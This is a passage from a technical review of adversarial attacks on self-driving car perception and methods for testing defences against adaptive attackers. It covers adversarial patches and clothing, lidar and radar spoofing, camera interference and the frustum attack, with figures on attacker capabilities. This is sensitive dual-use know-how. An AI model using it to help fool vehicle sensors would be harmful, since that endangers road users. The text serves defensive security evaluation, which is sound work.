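The multiplication is no longer valid when an attacker can affect both sensors, because the attacker can make them fail together. Khan and colleagues think this mistake is widespread in driving research, where people assume that fusing several sensors is secure because the sensors back each other up. To challenge that assumption, they simulated an attacker who makes a false pedestrian appear to the camera and the lidar in the same place at the same time. They inserted pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and added matching clusters of lidar points, and the fused system reported a pedestrian that was not there. Comparing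 the sensors should have exposed a fault in either one, but because both showed the false pedestrian, their agreement made it more convincing.

The experiment was a simulation in which the researchers edited the recordings directly, and they did not claim that anyone could produce the same effect on a road in all conditions. A real attacker would have to aim at both sensors and keep the two signals within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. Manufacturers can't use the experiment to estimate how likely such an attack is, but it shows that the one-in-a-million figure is not a valid estimate either.

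Fault analysis is still valid for accidental faults, such as dirt on a lens, because nobody plans them. A team makes a mistake when it applies a probability calculated for accidents to an opponent.

### Keeping the defence secret

Companies don't publish the details of their perception systems, but that is a weak reason to assume attackers won't know them. Cryptographers rejected a similar assumption long ago. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the apparatus. Only the key should have to stay secret, because users can change it if it leaks.

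*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually clear test of the argument from secrecy, because it makes the argument and then checks what happens without secrecy. The defence protects an image classifier from attackers who can submit pictures and see the confidence scores. The attacker makes a small change to the image and keeps it if the correct label's lead over the runner-up shrinks. The defence hardly ever alters the label, but it adjusts the scores so that, over short stretches, the lead appears to grow when it is shrinking. The attacker therefore discards the useful changes and keeps the useless ones.

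The researchers argue that in practice attackers do not know the defence, and would need many extra queries and much manual effort to work it out. They then tested it against attackers who know that the scores point the wrong way. One attack searches in both directions, and the other reverses the usual rule. They also tested a second version of the defence, which changes the scores along a smooth wave to make the reversal harder to exploit. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after 100 queries, so higher numbers are better for the defence.

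| Attack | No defence | First version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| **Searches both directions** | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| **Reversed** | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The reversed attack has no effect on the undefended classifier, whose accuracy stays at 94.78 per cent, so a passive tester would never choose it. Yet it is the most effective of the three attacks against the first version of the defence. The gap between the passive and active results is at least 24 points for the first version and about 2 for the smooth one. Anyone who expected the secret to be kept would choose the first version, because it is 3 points more accurate in the passive test. If the secret gets out, it is 19 points less accurate than the smooth one. The two adaptive attacks are simple, so a more determined search might well hurt the smooth version too.

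A defence would probably be hard to keep secret in a car, because an attacker can buy or rent one and test it in private. Some of the software is already public. OpenPilot, for example, is open source, so Chen, Wang and colleagues could test its distance model directly. An attacker also doesn't always need to know what the defence is. The reinforcement-learning attack by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues got past a defence without any prior information about it, by learning from the responses to its queries.

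Relying on secrecy is sound when the secret works like a cryptographic key. If a lidar varies the timing of its pulses at random, an attacker may know exactly how the scheme works and still be unable to predict the next pulse. Such a scheme should be tested against an attacker who knows everything except the random values. Keeping a design secret can also delay attackers, which may be worthwhile. But a manufacturer can't quickly replace a leaked design in every car on the road, so anyone making a security claim that depends on a secret design should explain what protection remains after a leak.

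### "Real attackers are not that clever"

The best argument for passive models is that people have little reason to compute an elaborate pattern to hide a stop sign when they could pull the sign out of the ground.

Much of the field was studying changes to images too small for a person to notice, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found few convincing cases where an attacker would need them in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows them down. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (a gradient measures how each pixel affects the model's output), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined phishing pages that had got past a machine-learning detector in commercial use. The criminals had used simple tricks,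 such as altering the company logos on the page.

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, apply similar reasoning to driving. They find that published attacks commonly assume one or more of four things: access to the model's parameters, access to its output, the ability to alter the camera's images directly, or a physical object in the right place on the right road. They argue that a realistic attacker does not know the model's design, which manufacturers guard, or the full training data, and would find it difficult to tamper with sensor data in real time. They add that weather, light and traffic keep changing, so an attack that works in one place may fail in another. Attackers can try to get round the secrecy of the design by computing an attack on a similar model, but Marchiori and colleagues cite evidence that this works less well than commonly believed.

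Tests on real cars give this view some support. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), presented at the NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried sign attacks from the academic literature on commercial vehicles. Some attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, the attacker has to fool the camera continuously from the moment the sign comes into view, because a single good frame is enough for the system to store it.

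The low overall rate is good news about already published attacks, but the researchers behind them worked on academic models and had not designed the attacks for cars with a memory. The rate is therefore a passive result, in the sense used earlier. The same memory could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a brief success would persist.

Outside the laboratory, interference with satellite navigation is by far the most common form of attack on the sensors of large vehicles. In 2017, receivers on ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport on land. The International Air Transport Association counted 220 per cent more losses of GPS signal on airliners in 2024 than in 2021, a figure that covers jamming as well as false signals. Much of this interference comes from regions at war, where the intended targets are probably drones and missiles.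 The people running the transmitters neither know nor care what checks an airliner makes on its position, so to the airliner they are passive adversaries, however sophisticated they may be.

The opposite happened to robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023. Activists who objected to the driverless cars found that placing a traffic cone on a car's bonnet made it stop and stay where it was, and they encouraged others to do the same. They computed no gradients, but they chose the cone because of how the car responded to it, which makes them active adversaries by the definition used here. They would presumably have tried something else if the cars had been changed to ignore cones. Marchiori and colleagues anticipate such attacks, suggesting that more automation makes it easier to disrupt a vehicle by crude means, even if a precisely targeted error remains difficult to cause.

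An adversary can therefore be unsophisticated without being passive. The argument from real attackers is a reason to leave out adversaries who know every weight in the model, but not those who notice that something failed and try another way. The phishing criminals altered their logos because detectors look for logos.

### When a passive model is fair

A passive model is most clearly justified when the vehicle is a bystander. If the attack is aimed at someone else, or if no attacker could learn or care how this particular vehicle responds, no one will adapt the attack to it. For example, an airline testing how its aircraft cope with GPS interference near a war zone can reasonably start from recordings of interference that crews have encountered. The airline would need to revisit this assumption if anyone gained a reason to target it.

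A passive model may also be reasonable if an attacker has no chance to learn how to defeat the defence. Besides the defence being secret, the attacker must be unable to practise on a copy, must get few attempts, and must not be able to tell from the vehicle's behaviour whether an attempt worked. A small research robot used for a week on a closed site might meet these conditions, but a car that anyone can buy does not, because an attacker can buy one and practise on it for as long as the car is on sale.

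Physical limits can also justify a passive model, if they rule out an attacker's crude responses to the defence as well as the refined ones. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to name the simplest change an informed attacker would try, and explain why the equipment can't produce it or why the defence would still work.

Passive tests are also useful when they don't have to stand in for a real attacker. They make a good first filter, because a team can reject a defence that fails against a fixed attack without running an adaptive study. Stored attacks are also well suited to checking software updates, since a defence that stopped a recorded attack last month but misses it today has probably been damaged by a change made in between. And a researcher who wants to show that an undefended system is vulnerable needs only one attack that works.

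If a supplier sells protection for a fleet of cars on public roads, none of these conditions is likely to hold for long. The supplier can still report the passive result, but should say that it covers only the attacks tested and not use it to claim that the cars resist attackers.

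## Testing a camera defence against an attacker who knows it

To claim more than a passive result, a supplier has to attack its own defence using everything it knows about how the defence works. Researchers developed this method mainly on image classifiers, and it carries over to a car's object detector with a few changes. People who have worked hard on a defence easily believe that it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks them to try as hard as they can at that point to prove themselves wrong.

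### Building the attack

The tester starts by writing down what the defence assumes about an attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 patch defences, most of which try to find and remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. One of them, LGS, looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches, so they depend on new patches resembling those examples. The tester can then try an attack that violates each assumption, such as a smoother patch or one unlike anything in the training set. The evaluations in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* all began this way, with a search through the defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail. Complicated defences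 often turned out to depend on only one or two of their parts.

Next, the tester puts the defence inside the attacker's objective, the quantity that the search for a patch tries to make small. Let x be an image, δ a patch, and t the viewing conditions, such as angle, distance and light. A(x, δ, t) is the image with the patch in it, f is the detector, and L is the detector's confidence in the object that the attacker wants to hide. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for

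δ₀ = the δ in S that minimises E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ) ) ],

where S is the set of patches the threat model permits and E is the average over images and viewing conditions. Now add a defence h, which filters the image before detection and may make random choices r. The informed attacker looks for

δ* = the δ in S that minimises E[ L( f( h( A(x, δ, t), r ) ) ) ],

and the average now covers r as well. The harm that δ₀ does to the defended system is the passive figure P from earlier. The harm that δ* does is the tester's estimate of the worst case, W.

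Some defences raise an alarm instead of altering the image, so the attacker has to fool the model without triggering the alarm. Adding these two goals together can fail badly if the alarm's score swings over a huge range while the model's score barely moves, because no single weighting balances them and the search stalls. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* avoided this by treating "alarm" as one more label that the classifier could give, on a similar scale to the others. The paper found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a related mistake, which is to choose an objective whose best value does not correspond to a successful attack, so that even a perfect search would return the wrong image.

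Most searches follow the gradient, and a filter can block it. Suppose the filter blanks every area that scores above a threshold. A tiny change to the patch usually leaves that yes-or-no decision as it was, so the gradient contains no information about how to avoid the filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a remedy called "backward pass differentiable approximation", or BPDA. The tester runs the real filter when computing the detector's output, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Many filters return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest substitute returns the image unchanged:

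the gradient of f(h(x)) at x̂ ≈ the gradient of f at h(x̂).

Each step of the search is then slightly wrong, and the search needs more steps, but it can still find a working attack. Using the substitute to compute the output as well makes the attack far weaker or useless. If BPDA fails too, the tester can use attacks that need no gradient, which try changes to see which ones lower the detector's confidence.

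An attack on a defence that makes random choices should average over those choices. One such defence, from 2018, resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it to 331 at a random position. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small set of fixed choices, which left the classifier with 32.8 per cent accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* averaged over the random choices at every step of its search and reduced the accuracy to zero. It is sensible to freeze the random choice first, check that the attack succeeds, and then bring the randomness back gradually. If the attack fails even with the randomness frozen, the attack itself is probably faulty.

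The same averaging covers viewing conditions, but an average can hide the conditions that matter most. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with scores 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. A person walking towards a car is within that range, so testers should report results at those angles separately.

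### Scoring the worst case

The tester should run several different attacks and score the defence on the worst result for each input. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the defended system still handles image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. With n images, there are two ways to summarise the results:

score by attack = the minimum over a of (1/n) Σₓ s(a, x)

score by input = (1/n) Σₓ the minimum over a of s(a, x)

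If one attack beats a defence on 40 of 100 test images and a second attack beats it on a different 40, the defence scores 60 per cent against each attack, but only 20 per cent against an attacker who can choose the right attack for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends scoring by input, which counts an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, partly because this stops people from comparing two defences on two different attacks.

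A printed patch complicates this because the attacker has to choose the print before the car arrives, and the same print has to work over many frames. Choosing a new attack for every frame would give the attacker too much freedom, so for a roadside print it is better to treat the whole approach to one location as the "input". Patch studies usually report average precision (AP), a score for detectors from 0 to 100 per cent, where a higher score under attack means a better defence. AP summarises a whole set of images and can't easily be split into single frames, so these studies tend to give the lowest AP under any one attack, which is the less demanding of the two scores.

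Finally, the tester checks whether the attacks themselves were faulty. An attack that may change the image without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else. Allowing larger changes should never reduce the success rate. Random guessing should not find successful attacks that a gradient search missed. Doubling the number of steps should not improve the result; if it does, the first search stopped too early. The attacks are also suspect if a single-step attack beats a many-step one, as happened in the stop-sign tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

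### When an informed attack does no better than a fixed one

W can never be smaller than P, so an adaptive search that produces a less harmful patch than the fixed one must have missed an attack the tester already had. This result shows a weakness in the search and is not evidence that the defence works.

A tie is harder to interpret. The fixed patch may already have been the best one available, perhaps because the defence has no effect, or the search may have failed to find a better one.

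*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so an ordinary gradient search fails. The defence's designers built a special attack for the encoding. They used it for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks computed against it, and then to test the trained model, which kept 80 per cent accuracy.

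The designers also tested the model on images computed against a model without the encoding. These reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, so they did more damage than the attack built to defeat the encoding. A better adaptive attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 30 per cent. An ordinary model with adversarial training kept about 50 per cent under the same limits, so the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the model had been trained to resist a weak attack and could not resist a strong one.

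A tester who gets this warning sign can start the adaptive search from the fixed patch, so that the search begins with at least the fixed patch's success. The tester can also remove the defence, confirm that the attack beats the bare detector, and then restore the defence in a weakened form. If the attack cannot beat a filter whose threshold is set far too high, it is too weak to test that filter at its normal setting.

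### How earlier evaluations failed

In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who did not know about them. On a set of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5 per cent of attacks by an unaware adversary, but an adversary who knew about it succeeded every time. The informed attacks had to change the images only about 10 per cent more than attacks on the undefended model.

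A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resisting an attacker with full knowledge. Seven depended on blocking or confusing the gradient. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences held up as originally claimed. Both used adversarial training, and one had been presented as giving only modest protection.

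Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more defences with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper describes successful attacks on all 13 recent defences it examined, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. These new attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported much the same pattern in defences for language models.

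When a supplier reports that it tested a defence against adaptive attacks, the buyer should ask what the attacks optimised, how the tester dealt with blocked gradients, and whether the adaptive attacks did more damage than the fixed ones.

### Eleven patch defences on the same test

Designers of patch defences have mostly tested them on different attacks, detectors and patch sizes, so their published scores are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues gave 11 defences the same test. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. In the main comparison, the patches were meant to hide people. Nine of the defences try to remove the patch or its effect. The other two are certified defences, which offer a proof under strict assumptions about the patch.

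The paper calls this a white-box setting and the worst case for the detectors. That is accurate for the detectors, since the attackers had full knowledge of each one. However, they computed the patches without any defence in place, so the main comparison is a passive test in the terms used here.

The three leading defences have nearly the same mean AP. The table also gives each one's lowest AP on any combination of attack and detector, and includes SAC for contrast. With no defence, the mean AP was 30.74 per cent.

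| Defence | Mean AP | Worst AP | Detector in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NutNet** | 76.53% | 55.79% | DDETR |
| **PAD** | 76.12% | 40.99% | CenterNet |
| **NAPGuard** | 75.94% | 46.93% | DDETR |
| **SAC** | 60.88% | 20.62% | DDETR |

NutNet's mean is less than half a point above PAD's, but its worst result is almost 15 points better. The worst result deserves more weight, even in a passive test, because an attacker can look up which patch works best against a particular detector and print it. The mean would be a reasonable basis for choosing if the faults were random.

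Results also differ between detectors in ways the overall figures don't show. On YOLOv7, the mean AP for people was 63.66 per cent with NutNet, slightly below the 65.14 per cent with no defence. PAD reached 75.95 per cent and NAPGuard 77.74 per cent. A buyer whose cars run YOLOv7 would have good reason to ignore the overall ranking, and any buyer should ask for results on the detector they use.

Another common measure, how accurately a defence locates the patch, was a poor guide to how well the defence resisted attacks. NAPGuard was by far the best at locating patches, while NutNet was only average, yet fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. A defence needs to restore the detection of the person, and it can do that without outlining the patch precisely.

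Defences that learn from examples performed poorly against unfamiliar patches. Against a type called AdvCloak, a detector protected by SAC had an AP of 4.17 per cent for people. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, the AP rose to 71.29 per cent. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.29 to 22.36 per cent. A more varied training set can help, but in these tests the attacker could not compute a new patch after the retraining.

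### Is PAD robust, or just hard to attack?

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which easily got past SAC but hardly affected PAD. NutNet, which did best overall in the passive comparison, was affected more than DIFFender, which had one of the lowest mean scores. A ranking based on fixed patches may therefore not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence.

There is reason to be cautious about choosing PAD, despite its success. PAD uses a large image-segmentation model to look for areas that do not fit their surroundings, and Zheng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through that model. Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study also looked strong because their gradients were hard to use. DIFFender's resistance has a similar explanation. Its model makes random choices, which complicate the attacker's search, and the attacker's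 standard response is to average over those choices.

Zheng and colleagues give a different explanation for Jedi and a defence called Zmask. They argue that a patch needs the very properties these defences look for, so an attacker who avoids the defence has to make the attack less effective. Zmask, for example, looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector's network, and a patch that causes less of it also fools the detector less. This explanation would be more reassuring if it held, because better methods of searching for patches would not remove the trade-off.

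PAD is also very slow, taking roughly 30 seconds per image, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour would cover more than 400 metres while PAD processed one frame. The delay also makes PAD slow to test. A search of ordinary size might process 376 images 100 times each, or 37,600 images in total. On one machine, the filtering alone would take about 45 minutes with NutNet and two weeks with PAD. A researcher comparing 11 defences might reasonably decide against running the full search, but an attacker with several machines and one target could still run it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states that a defence is no more robust for making attacks take ten times as long to compute.

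PAD could still be hard to fool as well as hard to search against. To find out, a tester could replace its segmentation step with a simple substitute when computing gradients, train a faster imitation of PAD and try patches computed against it on the original, or use attacks that need no gradient. The photographs of printed patches suggest another attack. PAD did worse on them than many of its rivals because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, so an attacker might be able to hide a person by causing PAD to remove them. Until someone has tried such attacks, it is fairer to say that no effective attack on PAD has been found yet than to call it robust.

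### One set of clothes against nine defences

Even a well-built adaptive patch must stay within the size the threat model allows. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the patch grows. Their results can be used to separate the effect of patch size from the effect of knowing the defence.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the detector's network because patches tend to produce them. In earlier work, the standard patch was a square with sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person. The team lengthened the sides to as much as 1.5 times the standard, which gives 2.25 times the area. They kept every patch at 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, so the larger patches had no more values to optimise.

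At the standard patch size, the undefended detector had an AP of 37.30 per cent, while FNC kept it above 53 per cent even against patches computed to defeat FNC. Fixed patches never got the defended detector's AP below 60 per cent, even at the largest size. But when the attacker knew about FNC and also used the larger patch, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. A test that varied only the patch size, or only the attacker's knowledge, would have made FNC look effective.

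A board that size is impractical to carry around, so the researchers printed their patterns on shirts and trousers. They computed the pattern for one outfit to fool the undefended detector, a widely used model called Faster R-CNN, and the pattern for another to fool three versions of it at once: undefended, protected by adversarial training, and protected by FNC. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector failed to report the person with at least 50 per cent confidence.

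The second outfit had an attack success rate of 96.06 per cent against the undefended detector, according to the paper's abstract (96.09 per cent in its detailed results), and at least 64.84 per cent against each of the nine defended detectors.

| Defence | Outfit made with no defence in mind | Outfit made against defended detectors too | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial training** | 5.47% | 64.84% | 59 points |
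| **LGS** | 28.12% | 82.81% | 55 points |
| **IDBD** | 25.00% | 69.53% | 45 points |
| **UDF** | 72.66% | 81.25% | 9 points |
| **Jedi** | 78.91% | 87.50% | 9 points |
| **FNC** | 95.31% | 98.44% | 3 points |
| **APE** | 92.19% | 94.53% | 2 points |
| **SAC** | 96.09% | 96.09% | 0 |
| **NAPGuard** | 96.09% | 96.09% | 0 |

Six of the nine defences had already failed against the first outfit, whose makers had not taken them into account. The pattern that beat them covered most of the body. SAC and NAPGuard apparently contributed nothing, since their results were identical to those of the undefended detector. Jedi's high failure rate also suggests that a pattern this large does not have to be made weaker to escape Jedi.

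The attacker's knowledge mattered for the other three defences, most clearly for adversarial training, which stopped nearly every attack with the first outfit but only about a third of those with the second. The evidence is less clear for LGS and IDBD, because the second outfit defeated them even though it was computed against other defences. An attacker who adapts can sometimes succeed without guessing the right defence, but a wrong guess can make the attack less effective. A third outfit, computed against adversarial training alone, succeeded only 46.88 per cent of the time against FNC, and a detector with no defence also caught its wearer more often.

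The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because clothes also wrap around the body and remain visible from behind, and the tests included no small version of the same pattern. They used two people and a detector without the tracking or second sensor that a car would probably have.

The clothes may not count as "breaking" these defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* holds that an attack outside the stated threat model is informative but does not refute the original claim. If a supplier promised protection only against patches of the standard size, a patterned shirt does not prove the supplier wrong. But pedestrians do wear patterned shirts, so a buyer should ask why the promise does not cover them.

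### Replies from 2026

A defender can train the detector on each new patch as it appears. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested this over several rounds with the YOLOv10 detector, computing patches against the current version and then training the detector to resist them. Later patches did more damage than the first, though the detector also became more resistant with training. But each retrained detector recovered only part of its normal performance against the next patches. A score measured after the detector is retrained, but before the attacker computes new patches, is therefore too favourable to the defence.

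Largely the same group that made the clothes published a more direct reply, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026), which combines a filter with adversarial training. The filter, called ASD, separates an image into fine and coarse detail and blurs any area where the detail is unusually strong. An attacker can get past the filter with a fainter pattern, but adversarial training teaches a detector to resist faint patterns.

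The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of both parts and tried three adaptive attacks with an ordinary patch. The first followed the gradient through the whole system. The second also penalised strong detail. The third used only low-contrast patches, too faint to trigger the filter. The table gives the AP under each attack, where a higher AP is better for the defence.

| Adaptive attack | Filter alone | Filter with adversarial training |
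|---|---|---|
| **Gradient through the whole system** | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| **Penalty on strong detail** | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| **Low-contrast patches only** | 58.78% | 92.71% |

Of the three attacks, the low-contrast attack worked best against the filter alone but worst against the combination. A tester who chose it for its success against the filter and reused it on the combination would have reported 92.71 per cent, even though a better attack was available.

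In the first column, the first attack reduced the AP only to 71.68 per cent. The attack was free to choose low-contrast patches, so a thorough search should have reduced the AP to 58.78 per cent or lower. It probably failed to do so because the gradient passes through the blurring but not through the filter's yes-or-no decision about where to blur. The first attack may have the same weakness against the combined defence, in which case the AP of 88 per cent is too high.

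The reasoning behind the design also has a gap. The paper proves that a small change to the pixels produces only weak detail. Its conclusion that the attacker is trapped depends on the reverse, that weak detail means a small change, which does not follow. The inside of a flat patch of colour has no detail, however much it differs from what it covers. The attack that penalises detail comes closest to exploiting this, and it was the most effective of the three against the combination. The researchers ran it with only one fixed weight on the penalty, so trying other weights would be an easy way to strengthen the test.

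Even so, this evaluation is much better than most of those described above, and the results are encouraging. Across two patch attacks and two clothing attacks, each adapted to the defence, the combination had an average AP of 68.69 per cent on Faster R-CNN. The best earlier defence, given the same adversarial training, reached about 47 per cent. The lowest of the four results was 54.64 per cent, against camouflage clothing. On another detector, FCOS, the same kind of clothing reduced the AP to 31.77 per cent.

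In one clothing attack the pattern had to repeat like wallpaper, and in the other it had to look like camouflage. The outfit that beat nine defences had neither restriction, so these scores don't show whether ASD would have stopped it. The physical test used existing videos of people in adversarial clothes made before ASD existed. That part of the evaluation is passive because none of the clothes had a pattern designed to beat ASD.

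## Testing defences against injected signals

An injected signal, unlike a patch, falsifies the measurement itself, so a defence can check whether that measurement is physically possible. Several defences for lidar and other active sensors do this. Testing one properly requires looking for false measurements that would pass the check.

### How a sensor reports what is not there

A lidar measures the time t between a pulse and its return and computes the distance r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A one-nanosecond error moves a point by 15 centimetres, so an attacker who wants to place a ghost at a chosen distance must control the delay very precisely.

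An attacker who waits for a lidar pulse before responding can only fake points at their own distance or beyond, because the response can't reach the car sooner than an ordinary echo from the same spot. To fake a closer point, the attacker has to send light before the pulse arrives. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier spoofing systems relied on lidars firing in a regular pattern, which lets an attacker predict the next pulse.

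Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that a lidar treats a missing return as empty space. An attacker can therefore hide an object by stopping its genuine echo from registering, without making anything else appear in its place.

Car radars usually send a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo comes back, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the object's distance. An attacker who transmits a similar sweep with a chosen delay creates a false frequency difference, which makes the radar detect an object that isn't there. Small changes from one sweep to the next can also fake the object's speed.

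An attacker can make a camera record false light or disturb its circuits directly. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied electromagnetic interference that makes the camera lose rows of the image. The software then assigns the wrong colours to the rows around the gap, leaving coloured strips across the image. The team simulated these strips on 10,000 driving photographs. In clear weather, one detector's mean average precision fell from 75.5 per cent to 64.7 per cent with one to six strips, and to 25.0 per cent with 13 to 20.

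Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against 300 images from real interference and found no statistically significant difference in how much the two impaired a range of detectors. This supports the simulation but does not prove that it is equivalent to real interference. The real images were also pictures rephotographed in a laboratory, not street scenes.

The strips were not computed to fool a particular network, which weakens the argument in *AD²* that an informed attacker would need very precise interference.

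### The attacker's physical limits

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found that an attacker could reliably create up to 200 points in the output of one common lidar of the time, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, and place them to within about 10 centimetres. A real car directly ahead returns roughly 2,000 points. At 5 to 8 metres, 10 degrees covers a width of 0.9 to 1.4 metres, which is narrower than a car.

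Aiming is also difficult because the attacker's beam has to stay on a small sensor while the victim drives and the angle and distance keep changing. Hallyburton and colleagues moved other cars in their physical experiments, but the victim and the attacker's laser stood still. They wrote in 2021 that nobody had fully demonstrated the tracking needed to attack a moving victim, although other researchers were working on it.

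Power limits projected-light attacks on cameras, as described earlier, but an attacker tends to have a power advantage against radar. The radar's own signal has to travel to the object and back, and only a little of it returns, while the attacker's signal travels only one way.

Only some of these limits are permanent. An attacker can never answer a pulse before receiving it, whatever equipment they buy. But the figures of 200 points and 10 degrees come from one team's hardware and one lidar model in 2020, and earlier work had managed only 60 points. Anyone who uses such figures in a threat model should expect to revise them during the life of the car.

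### CARLO and SVF

Those 60 points had already been enough to make a detector falsely report a car a few metres ahead. Sun, Cao and colleagues investigated why so few points worked. Detectors have to recognise cars that are mostly hidden behind other cars, and these also return few points. The networks had learned to accept sparse clusters, but had not learned that a sparse cluster is plausible only when something is in front of it.

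The team attacked lidar detectors by taking the point patterns of partly hidden cars and placing them 5 to 8 metres ahead on open road. The attack needed no knowledge of the detector. It succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on average across three types of detector, and over 95 per cent with the maximum number of points. Retraining two of the detectors on examples of the attack reduced its success rate only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent on one and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent on the other, and made both much worse at finding genuine cars that were hard to see.

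Their first defence, CARLO, checks each detected car after the detector has reported it. If a car is really there, laser light stops at its surface, and the space inside and behind it stays in shadow. If there is no car, the light passes through. CARLO measures this in two ways:

f = the part of the detected box that laser light crosses freely ÷ the whole box

g = the number of points behind the box ÷ all points in the same cone of view

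Both ratios, f and g, should be low for a real car and high for a fake one. Computing g takes about 5 milliseconds, but points reflected from the ground make it unreliable in borderline cases. Computing f takes about 100 milliseconds but separates real and fake cars more cleanly. CARLO therefore computes g for every car and f only for doubtful cases, taking an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car.

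The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector. One network processes the scene as viewed from the lidar's position, where it is easy to see which objects block others, and scores each point by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. A second network then uses the points and their scores to find cars. CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5 per cent, and SVF cut it to 2.3 per cent.

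Sun, Cao and colleagues also attacked their own defences. Against CARLO, they reasoned that an informed attacker would try to get the detector to draw a smaller box round the false points, since a tighter box contains less empty space. Their search minimised

L + λV,

where L is low when the detector reports a car, V is the volume of the box, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attack failed. According to the paper, the search could only transform the false points as a group, which barely altered the size of the box. So the search had almost no control over the quantity it was supposed to reduce, and its failure says little about what a better search could do.

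The test of SVF had a different weakness. The existing attack software worked with a detector that the team could not retrain for SVF, so they attacked only the scoring network. Every set of false points had an average score below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. This is better evidence than the CARLO result because the attack targeted something it could change, but it still moved the points in the same restricted way.

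The paper describes the physical rules behind CARLO as very difficult, if not impossible, for an attacker to break. It also warns that the team devised the adaptive attacks itself and that other researchers might find stronger ones.

### The frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues found a stronger attack by changing where the false object appears. A single camera image shows the direction of a car but gives only weak clues to its distance. The rectangle drawn around a real car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid of space, or frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. If an attacker puts false lidar points inside that frustum, in front of or behind the real car, they line up with the real car in the image.

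The attacker has to know roughly where the real car is, but needs no access to the victim's software. The false points do not need to form the outline of a car, since a random cluster worked about as well. In one example, a fused system received 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a car that had returned 238 genuine ones. The system reported the car at the false position and no longer detected it at the true one.

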